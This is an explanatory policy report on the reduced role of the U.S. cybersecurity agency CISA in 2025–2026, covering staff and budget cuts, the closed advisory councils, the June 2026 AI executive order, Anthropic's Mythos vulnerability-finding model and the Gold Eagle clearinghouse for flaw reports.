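# The White House AI task force of 2026 and the absence of the cybersecurity agency CISA

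## What CISA does and who protects American infrastructure

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on artificial intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). One of its duties, in Trump's words, is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water and banking (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The announcement did not name the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that Congress set up in 2018 for much the same work. A month later, Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) reported that experts thought the task force could run into trouble without CISA. Whether they are right depends partly on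 what CISA can do for a power company or a water utility that no other part of the government does.

### Critical infrastructure and its owners

The U.S. government defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This standard wording appears in a 2020 executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, communications, health care and emergency services.

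AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that called for adding it, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had taken the opposite view in July, when he told an audience that AI technologies are capabilities that depend on infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He allowed that some of what makes AI work is "probably critical". He also said that CISA was moving away from labelling whole industries and towards identifying the particular systems whose compromise would do the most damage, such as power grid connections or health care databases.

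Private companies own most of this infrastructure, though the often-cited figure of 85 percent has no clear origin. Some sectors have regulators with real powers, but many do not, so federal protection against hackers depends largely on persuading owners to cooperate. The results were uneven long before 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes some partnership schemes that drew little interest from companies and others that seem to have helped active communities form around them.

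### Orders for agencies, offers for companies

CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and its director reports to the department's secretary. Congress created it through an act of 16 November 2018, which renamed an existing office, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, and gave it a director and separate divisions for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. Congress specified that the act gave the secretary no new regulatory or enforcement authorities, so CISA started with no more power over companies than the old office had.

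CISA's first job is to defend the networks of civilian federal agencies, and it can give those agencies orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding operational directives, which the Code defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency", and CISA does this work on the secretary's behalf. For an urgent threat, the secretary can issue an emergency directive, which can require an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system. Homeland Security staff may also search for intruders inside federal systems without telling the agency first. These powers do not cover national security systems, or military and intelligence systems whose compromise would cripple those agencies' missions. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence set the rules for those military and intelligence systems.

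CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws quickly and allows them to put off the rest. Agencies rank each flaw by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. CISA noted that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Banks and power companies can use the same method, but the directive is only advice for them.

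CISA's second job is to help the operators of infrastructure. The director must provide them with analysis, expertise and technical assistance "upon request". Operators may share data about threats with CISA, but under the Code the relevant provision cannot be read as requiring them to. The director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom to help, and a company cannot demand a service because a competitor received it.

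In one narrow exception, CISA's director may issue a subpoena when staff find an industrial control system on the internet with a specific security hole and cannot identify its owner. The subpoena is for records that would identify the owner, and it may cover no more than 20 devices or systems. The director must coordinate with the Justice Department, including the FBI, to avoid disturbing an investigation, and must notify the owner within seven days of receiving the information. CISA can warn the owner about the hole but cannot make the owner close it.

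A second compulsory power was close to taking effect in autumn 2026. A 2022 law will require many operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the agency finishes the detailed rule, which it had not done as of September.

### What an operator gets

CISA's most widely available service is information. It publishes alerts and advisories, and keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using. It also used to send a weekly bulletin of flaws with their severity scores, but CISA (2026) announced that this would end on 28 September because severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. The alerts and catalogue continue. Andersen has said that CISA gives state governments the same guidelines and warnings that it gives federal agencies, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA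 Pushes Collaborative Strategy to Strengthen Cyber Defenses*.

CISA also scans operators' systems for free if they sign up. The scans find equipment that an organisation has left reachable from the internet and check it for known flaws, and CISA reports the results weekly. For a utility with no security staff, these scans may be the only regular security check. In 2023 CISA worked with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA) to encourage water utilities to sign up (ASDWA, *CISA's Free Cyber Vulnerability Scanning Service for Water Utilities*, 2023).

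CISA must also place a cybersecurity coordinator in each state, who advises local organisations and acts as a main contact when they prepare for or respond to an attack. Regional staff also carried out free assessments, but CISA confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive in September 2026 that they would no longer perform six of them. The six covered topics such as readiness for ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays), incident handling, and dependence on outside suppliers. CISA said it dropped them to reduce redundancy. It now points operators to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*.

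It is hard to judge how much operators lost. In comments published in Alger (2026), *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, Denis Calderone, the technology chief of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued that the assessments measured where an organisation stood, while the goals help it decide what to fix first, and that no adviser now sits down with the operator to interpret the results. But he conceded that there is no public data on how many operators used the assessments or whether they worked, and he doubted that regional staff could ever have reached all of the country's 50,000 or so small water utilities. Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, wants the assessments replaced with something better rather than restored.

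The law requires CISA to maintain "cyber hunt and incident response teams" that it can send when an attack happens. They help the victim restore service, work out what the intruder did and keep the intruder from returning. Specialists from private firms can join a team if the victim agrees.

Joint planning is CISA's least visible service and probably the one most relevant to the task force. CISA's *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (2025) includes planning, rehearsing and carrying out joint cyber defence operations among its objectives. The agency's operations centre has room for companies, intelligence officials and law enforcement officials to compare what they see. Such talks work better if companies can speak in confidence, but in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that had allowed this. Cybersecurity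 Dive reported that CISA was working on a replacement in early 2026.

The list of services may well change again. In late October CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented the strategy as part of rebuilding after staff cuts. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in those cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Some experts told Axios that they had doubted CISA's effectiveness at securing infrastructure even before the cuts.

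### The other federal bodies

CISA shares this field with several other parts of the government. The closest to the operators are the sector risk management agencies, federal departments or agencies that are each responsible for one sector: Energy for electricity, Treasury for finance and the EPA for water. They are supposed to know how their industry works. In coordination with CISA's director, they assess the sector's risks, recommend security measures, deal with its companies day to day and support the response to incidents. Congress widened these duties in the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

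The FBI investigates cyber incidents, and a 2016 presidential directive separated its work from CISA's. The directive gave the FBI the lead in pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping the victim. It assigned the office of the Director of National Intelligence to support both with intelligence. The director, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Sector agencies are meant to consult him about what intelligence their companies need, but his office does not run a scanning service or send repair teams.

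The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that it also has a cybersecurity directorate. The NSA's great strength is knowing what foreign hackers are doing, but that knowledge often comes from secret sources, so it is difficult to share with a utility whose staff have no security clearances.

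The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president and heads a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. The office can convene companies, and in 2026 it led the early calls with technology and security firms about AI models that can hack. It does not do the technical work itself. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA would normally help tell policymakers how threats are changing and how industry is responding.

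CISA mainly gives this arrangement a broader view of attacks. If the same intruder breaks into a water utility and a bank, the EPA may hear of one case and the Treasury of the other. Congress made CISA's operations centre a "Federal civilian interface" for sharing such information across sectors, so its staff should notice that the two cases are connected. The FBI might notice too if both victims call it, but its job is to build cases for prosecution, and some companies hesitate to involve criminal investigators.

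### A water utility finds an intruder

An operator at a small-town water utility might come in one morning and find that someone changed a chlorine setting overnight through a remote login that no employee recognises. The utility itself would first have to cut off the remote access, run the plant by hand and test the water, because no federal team would arrive in time to do any of that.

The utility's manager might then call CISA's coordinator for the state. CISA can advise by phone. If the manager asks and CISA agrees, it can also send a team to find out how the intruder got in, whether any other way in remains and how to restore the controls safely. Its analysts can compare the login with reports from other places and warn other operators who use the same equipment. A 2015 law protects companies that share this kind of technical data. CISA cannot order the plant to shut down or to replace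 the equipment.

The manager should also call the FBI, whose agents can seek warrants, trace the connection and work with prosecutors to bring charges. Investigators want to preserve the compromised computers, which can conflict with the utility's wish to have them clean and running by evening. CISA and the FBI should resolve that conflict so that the manager does not have to.

The EPA has expertise in water treatment that the other two lack. Its staff can help judge how the changed setting could have affected the water, and can alert other utilities. The EPA also regulates drinking water, and the 2018 act left its enforcement powers unchanged, so it can put pressure on a utility in ways that CISA cannot. However, those powers mostly concern the safety of the water, and only indirectly the security of the computers.

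The manager would probably never speak to the NSA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the intruder worked for a foreign government, analysts at those agencies might recognise the methods, and the utility would most likely get a usable version of what they know through CISA or the FBI. The National Cyber Director would not help with the clean-up, but might take an interest if a dozen other towns reported the same thing that week.

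CISA could also have found the utility's exposed login first, in a scan weeks earlier. If the utility had enrolled in the free service, the weekly report would have flagged the login. If it had not, and nobody at CISA could tell whose system it was, the director could have used his subpoena power to find out and warn the utility, which could have ignored the warning.

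## How CISA was weakened, January 2025 to May 2026

CISA already had a chief AI officer and was working on AI when Trump returned to office in January 2025. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security had published guidelines to help infrastructure operators deal with attacks that use AI, attacks on their own AI systems, and AI failures not caused by attacks. The guidelines drew on CISA's analysis of risks across infrastructure sectors. In mid-January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how AI companies and their customers could share information about attacks on AI systems.

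The Department of Homeland Security had a forum where AI companies and infrastructure operators could meet, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the board, and the department announced it in April 2024. The department's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), limited the board to giving advice and allowed it up to 35 members besides the secretary, who chaired it. Members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The department's Office of Partnership and Engagement ran the board, not CISA, though its subject, how to keep infrastructure safe as it adopts AI, was close to CISA's own. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on what AI developers, cloud companies and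 operators should each do.

The board lasted less than a year. The new administration dismissed its members on 20 January 2025. On 7 March, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board along with seven other advisory bodies. The notice cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to AI.

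The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run a centre for sharing information about AI threats, the first such centre not tied to a single sector. It also recommended that the department write guidance for companies on fixing flaws in AI systems and countering hackers who use AI, and that CISA update its incident response playbooks to cover AI. Cybersecurity Dive noted that layoffs could make it harder for CISA to manage such a centre.

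It is unclear how many of these recommendations the department has carried out. In December 2025 CISA and its Australian counterpart published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. These overlap with the guidance in the plan, but they mostly cover how operators should use AI, with less on how to withstand attackers who use it.

### Staff and money

Most of CISA's staff losses came in 2025. That April, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove some 1,300 people, including contractors. Most employees who left took buyouts or early retirement. By June about 1,000 had resigned or were on administrative leave, according to an employee quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). In October, during a government shutdown, Homeland Security moved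 to lay off about 176 more people. Many or all of them appeared to work at CISA, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025).

In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA had about 2,200 people. The agency had about 3,400 before Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*.

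Those figures are headcounts, while budget documents list funded positions, many of them vacant. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut CISA from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 and to reduce its budget by nearly $500 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). By June 2026, CISA had about 450 fewer people than the White House had proposed to fund for that fiscal year.

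Congress cut CISA's budget by less than the White House wanted. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than the year before. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that the deal included $20 million to fill critical jobs across five programmes, including threat hunting and security advisers. The deal also banned staff cuts that would leave CISA unable to do what the law requires.

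A dispute over immigration enforcement then delayed the funding. Homeland Security was partly shut down for 76 days before Trump signed the spending law on 30 April, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*. The law, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7147* (2026), gave CISA $2.219 billion for operations and $386 million for procurement. That was 9 percent less than in fiscal 2025, while most of the department got slightly more.

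By then the White House had asked for another cut, for fiscal 2027. News reports gave figures ranging from $361 million to $707 million. CyberScoop suggested that the White House's documents used different starting points because Congress had not yet passed the 2026 budget when officials wrote them. CISA's detailed request, which Cybersecurity Dive examined, proposed cutting $386 million and 867 positions.

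The request would leave CISA with 2,865 positions, more than the number of people it employed, so it would not necessarily shrink the workforce. Of the positions to be cut, 301 were already vacant. But the request would reduce particular services. CISA would carry out about 60 percent (possibly 240) fewer penetration tests, in which its staff try to break into an operator's systems to find weak points. It would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and $45 million for training partners. It would also cut spending by 75 percent on CyberSentry, a programme that runs intrusion sensors on the networks of operators who volunteer.

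But the request would also give CISA 53 more state coordinators, most of them junior staff to assist the existing ones, and eight people to help other agencies support their sectors. It also included 137 new "critical positions".

All of this was still a proposal in May 2026, so it does not count among CISA's losses. Some programmes had already ended. On 30 September 2025, for example, CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat warnings to state and local governments. The 2027 request would formally close CISA's inspections of chemical plants, but the law that authorised them had already lapsed.

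### The search for a director

CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, had worked on cybersecurity at the Energy Department and the Coast Guard and had broad support in the industry. The Senate committee took him off its hearing schedule in June 2025, reportedly because the FBI had not finished his background check. According to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026), senators then stalled his nomination more than once while pressing other demands. Plankey withdrew in April 2026.

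Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, and people in both parties seem to think he has done well. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told Starks that Andersen had brought stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he would gladly support Andersen for the permanent job. John Zangardi, a former chief information officer at Homeland Security, said morale had recovered somewhat.

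An acting director has less standing, however. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities at the White House and against other agencies. CISA had no confirmed director when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, which may partly explain CISA's absence from it. Acting service is also limited to 210 days. Montgomery thought a nomination would pause that limit, but he doubted there would be one. He said there was "just no appetite at the White House" to mention CISA to the president.

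About a week later Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analytics company Palantir. By then CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his hearing on 19 November LoSapio gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency, Geller (2026) reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. He promised to find the gaps and give the committee an analysis of them (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

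Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, asked LoSapio whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from CISA. He replied that he could not comment because he did not work there (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). The $385 million figure is almost the same as the cut the White House proposed for 2027, and larger than the cut Congress passed for 2026.

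LoSapio also denied at the hearing that the U.S. Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds on his nomination, which can delay a vote. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, noted that the holds would complicate his confirmation before Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

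### The closed councils

On 20 January 2025, the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. His memo, quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*, said the reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources". In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but objected that Huffman had dismissed the old ones before he had anyone to replace them, which would interrupt national security work.

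The people dismissed included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Biden administration had set up the board in 2022 to analyse major cyber incidents and recommend improvements, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025). Its role was a little like that of plane crash investigators. A hacked company has good reasons to keep the details private, so other companies may never learn how the intruder got in unless someone else investigates. Higgins (2025) reported that the board was investigating a Chinese hacking campaign when its members were dismissed. That investigation stopped, though nobody can say which later attacks its findings might have prevented.

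In March the administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in the same notice as the AI board. This was the closure that mattered most to operators. Since 2006 CIPAC had been the legal basis for two kinds of council in each sector, one made up of leading companies and trade associations and the other of the government agencies that dealt with them. CIPAC's meetings were exempt from the federal law that normally requires groups advising the government to meet in public and keep open records.

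The department gave little explanation for closing CIPAC. It said that the council had "fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*) and elsewhere suggested that CIPAC was too inflexible for modern threats. On a call the day after the notice appeared, CISA told members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name" (Hogan Lovells, *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*). CISA also said publicly that the councils' work would continue.

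Much of that work stopped anyway. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the closure effectively froze many meetings between agencies and operators. Several industry representatives said their sectors no longer discussed some sensitive matters with the government. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that many operators had also lost access to threat intelligence and support they had relied on. These accounts come from companies that wanted the protections back, but they describe changes that had already happened.

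On 30 June 2026, almost 16 months after CIPAC closed, Homeland Security announced its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and approves its members. It can have councils for single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. Its meetings are exempt from the open-meetings law, as CIPAC's were. CISA was still setting the system up in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

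Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had reassured companies that what they said would not get them into trouble with regulators. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's information sharing centre, said the government needed to deal with these legal risks if it wanted companies to share details of sensitive incidents. The department created ANCHOR-CI for two years at a time, which also worried Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the equivalent centre for water utilities. The new councils are meant to discuss current threats and make recommendations, so they are not an obvious substitute for the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigations.

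### The administration's reasons

Much of the hostility to CISA goes back to the 2020 election. Chris Krebs, then the agency's director, vouched for the security of the election, which Trump lost, and CISA worked with technology companies against online misinformation. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that when the president hears "CISA" he thinks of Krebs, not dams or chemical plants. In its 2027 budget, the White House accused CISA of having been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*.

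The official aim of the cuts was to return CISA to its "core mission" of protecting federal networks and helping operators defend themselves. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor as Secretary of Homeland Security, had said CISA was created to "hunt and harden systems" and had strayed from that, according to CPO Magazine's *Trump Proposes $707 Million Cut to CISA's Operating Budget*. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* reports that the White House also argued that some CISA offices duplicated work done elsewhere.

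These reasons fit some of the cuts better than others. The election security team, which the 2027 request would eliminate, had 14 people. Penetration tests, intrusion sensors and field advisers have nothing to do with online speech and are hard to distinguish from the core mission as the White House defines it.

CISA gave more practical reasons for several of the proposed cuts. It said that better technology would make CyberSentry cheaper to run, that partners could find free training elsewhere, and that more efficient contracts would save about $29 million on joint work with industry. It had also reviewed the 301 vacant positions and found none of them "mission-critical". Some of these claims may be right, but they are forecasts, as are the critics' warnings.

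Mullin, the secretary responsible for CISA, defended the agency's capacity in June 2026. "We're not going to fail on the mission," he told a congressional panel, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. He thought CISA needed about 2,800 people, well below the 3,400 it was able to hire. But he agreed with the agency's critics that it was short of people, telling Congress that month that "we don't have the personnel", according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*. In late June he called CISA "about half-staffed" compared with what it needed, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. That does not match his other figures, since 2,200 people is nearly 80 percent of 2,800.

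The administration had begun to reverse course before Mullin spoke. Andersen announced in March 2026 that CISA would hire more than 300 people, weeks before the White House proposed to eliminate hundreds of positions. CyberScoop reported that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said at the end of June that he was willing to work with Mullin on restaffing. By September CISA had hired about 250 people, who were waiting for security clearances. If all of them arrived and nobody left, CISA would have about 2,450 people, almost 1,000 fewer than before the cuts.

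### Doubts about CISA and AI

The staff cuts began before AI models became a major worry for network defenders. By May 2026 officials feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would make hackers much more dangerous. Axios reported that former officials and industry leaders doubted whether CISA could still help utilities, banks and other operators prepare.

CISA's chief AI officer had left in 2025 and had not been replaced. The agency also did not get access to the Mythos model at first, although other agencies did. That is a handicap for an agency that advises operators on new threats, because staff who cannot test a model must rely on others' accounts of what it can do.

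The people Axios interviewed also said CISA had lost influence. One industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with, and that employees no longer seemed free to work with industry as they once had. Another described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, the former Obama adviser, said it lacked "the bench strength" to take part in White House discussions about the threat. Some would later treat this weakness as a reason to work around CISA.

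These criticisms call for some caution because the industry sources were anonymous and several of the named critics had served in earlier administrations. Suzanne Spaulding ran the office that became CISA, and Jen Easterly was its director under Biden. They know the work well, but they also have a stake in the agency's reputation. Their main concern, future AI-driven attacks, was plausible but still a prediction.

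There is less direct evidence of how the cuts affected CISA's services than of the cuts themselves. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that those who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. A letter from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) described persistent vacancies at headquarters and noted that one of CISA's regional web pages appeared to misspell the acting director's name. These details suggest that the agency was under strain, but they do not show how many warnings went unsent or how many operators waited longer for help.

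In August 2026 House Democrats asked the GAO to examine how the staff losses had affected CISA's programmes, acknowledging in their letter that "little is known" about the effects (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked which activities had changed, what the agency and infrastructure operators thought the effects had been, and whether CISA was hiring people with the skills it had lost.

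## The June 2026 order and the Gold Eagle programme

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools.

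Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

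Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and many commercial products depend on it. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and knew of fixes for 629.

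That is about one in eight, though the count probably misses some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Anthropic had already written in May that people could no longer verify and fix flaws as fast as AI found them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Attackers benefit from the same advance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by August hackers could use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Anthropic wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that other companies would soon match Mythos. By November Anthropic had more models in the same class. A power company can no longer assume that a flaw in its software is safe because it has gone unnoticed for ten years.

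### The White House's first response

The White House reportedly began looking for weak points in American infrastructure in April, before Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models. This account comes from a news aggregator's summary, *White House Races to Identify Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities Before Next AI Model*. The summary described a task force under the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, that would cover power grids, telecommunications networks and other essential systems. If this task force was formed, it preceded the Super Intelligence Force by about six months and was separate from it.

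Reports with clearer sources describe meetings rather than a survey of weak points. Cairncross's office held two in late April, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials also encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy sector, Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026). The survey may well have happened, but there is little public evidence for it.

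CISA had lost staff to cuts and had no access to Mythos, so it was poorly placed to help. Cairncross and the Treasury Department were both negotiating access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Treasury's early involvement may help explain why Trump later put it in charge of the clearinghouse.

Officials disagreed in public about how much control the government should have over new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with medicines. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from this idea, according to AEI, a think tank. Members of Congress made a narrower request in a letter of 13 May, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). They asked Cairncross to bring government and industry together on a plan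 for handling the large number of flaw reports, and to give trusted defenders more access to the tools.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies and requires nothing of AI companies or infrastructure operators. The order mentions CISA's director in five places.

CISA's main assignment is in section 2(c). Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days, until 2 July, to issue binding directives and other guidance through CISA's director. These were meant to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, create or expand services that improve AI tools for defenders, and help state and local governments and infrastructure operators get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". Trump's examples of operators were rural hospitals,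 community banks and local utilities, which are the least likely to have their own security staff.

Section 2(d) created the clearinghouse, a central point for collecting reports of software flaws and getting the flaws fixed. Trump gave this job to the Treasury Secretary, also with a 30-day deadline. The secretary had to consult Cairncross and the directors of the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate who scans which software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes. AI companies and infrastructure operators could take part if they wished.

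Section 2 also set smaller tasks. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had 30 days to prioritise the defence of its own networks, as did the committee responsible for national security systems. The White House budget office also had 30 days to work with Cairncross and CISA to find grant money for developers of AI that detects flaws. The federal personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

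Section 3 concerns the AI models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. After consulting CISA's director and others, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model qualified and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government could choose together. Trump added that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so Wiles's view prevailed over Hassett's on this point.

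In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That clause does not involve CISA.

The June 2026 order gave CISA a role in the government's work on AI security four months before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. CISA was responsible for the directives, shared responsibility for the tests and the voluntary framework, and had to be part of the discussions about the clearinghouse and the grants. But the White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributed the directives to the Secretary of Homeland Security and did not mention CISA.

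CISA started its part of the work quickly, issuing Directive 26-04 eight days after the order. The directive told federal agencies which flaws to fix first. That week the acting director, Nick Andersen, also promised agencies access to an AI platform within days, according to IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the talks, one of whom worked at the White House, told Kelley for *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) that officials were considering having CISA coordinate Mythos scans of federal networks.

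Some specialists doubted that CISA could keep this up. Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, worried that the agency had too few people left to build programmes that were "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". Her colleague Aaron Turner expected that the remaining staff would need AI tools to evaluate AI models.

### A grid flaw passes through Gold Eagle

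The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, but said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Much of Gold Eagle relies on a system that CISA was already using, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Reports come in through this online platform, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. VINCE is CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's makers privately and gives them time to fix it, usually up to 90 days, before anyone publishes the details.

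Officials have described the connection between VINCE and Gold Eagle in different ways. Cairncross described VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle. In a notice of 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional tool that screens AI-generated reports, which then become cases in VINCE if they meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). People who report flaws in the traditional way should keep using VINCE, according to CISA guidance quoted by the law firm Wiley Rein in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

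The government has explained little about the steps in between, but a hypothetical case can show roughly how they should work. Suppose equipment in electrical substations uses open-source software to send readings to a control room, and a flaw in the code would let an outsider shut the equipment down. Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw of this general kind in open62541, open-source software that industrial machines use to exchange data.

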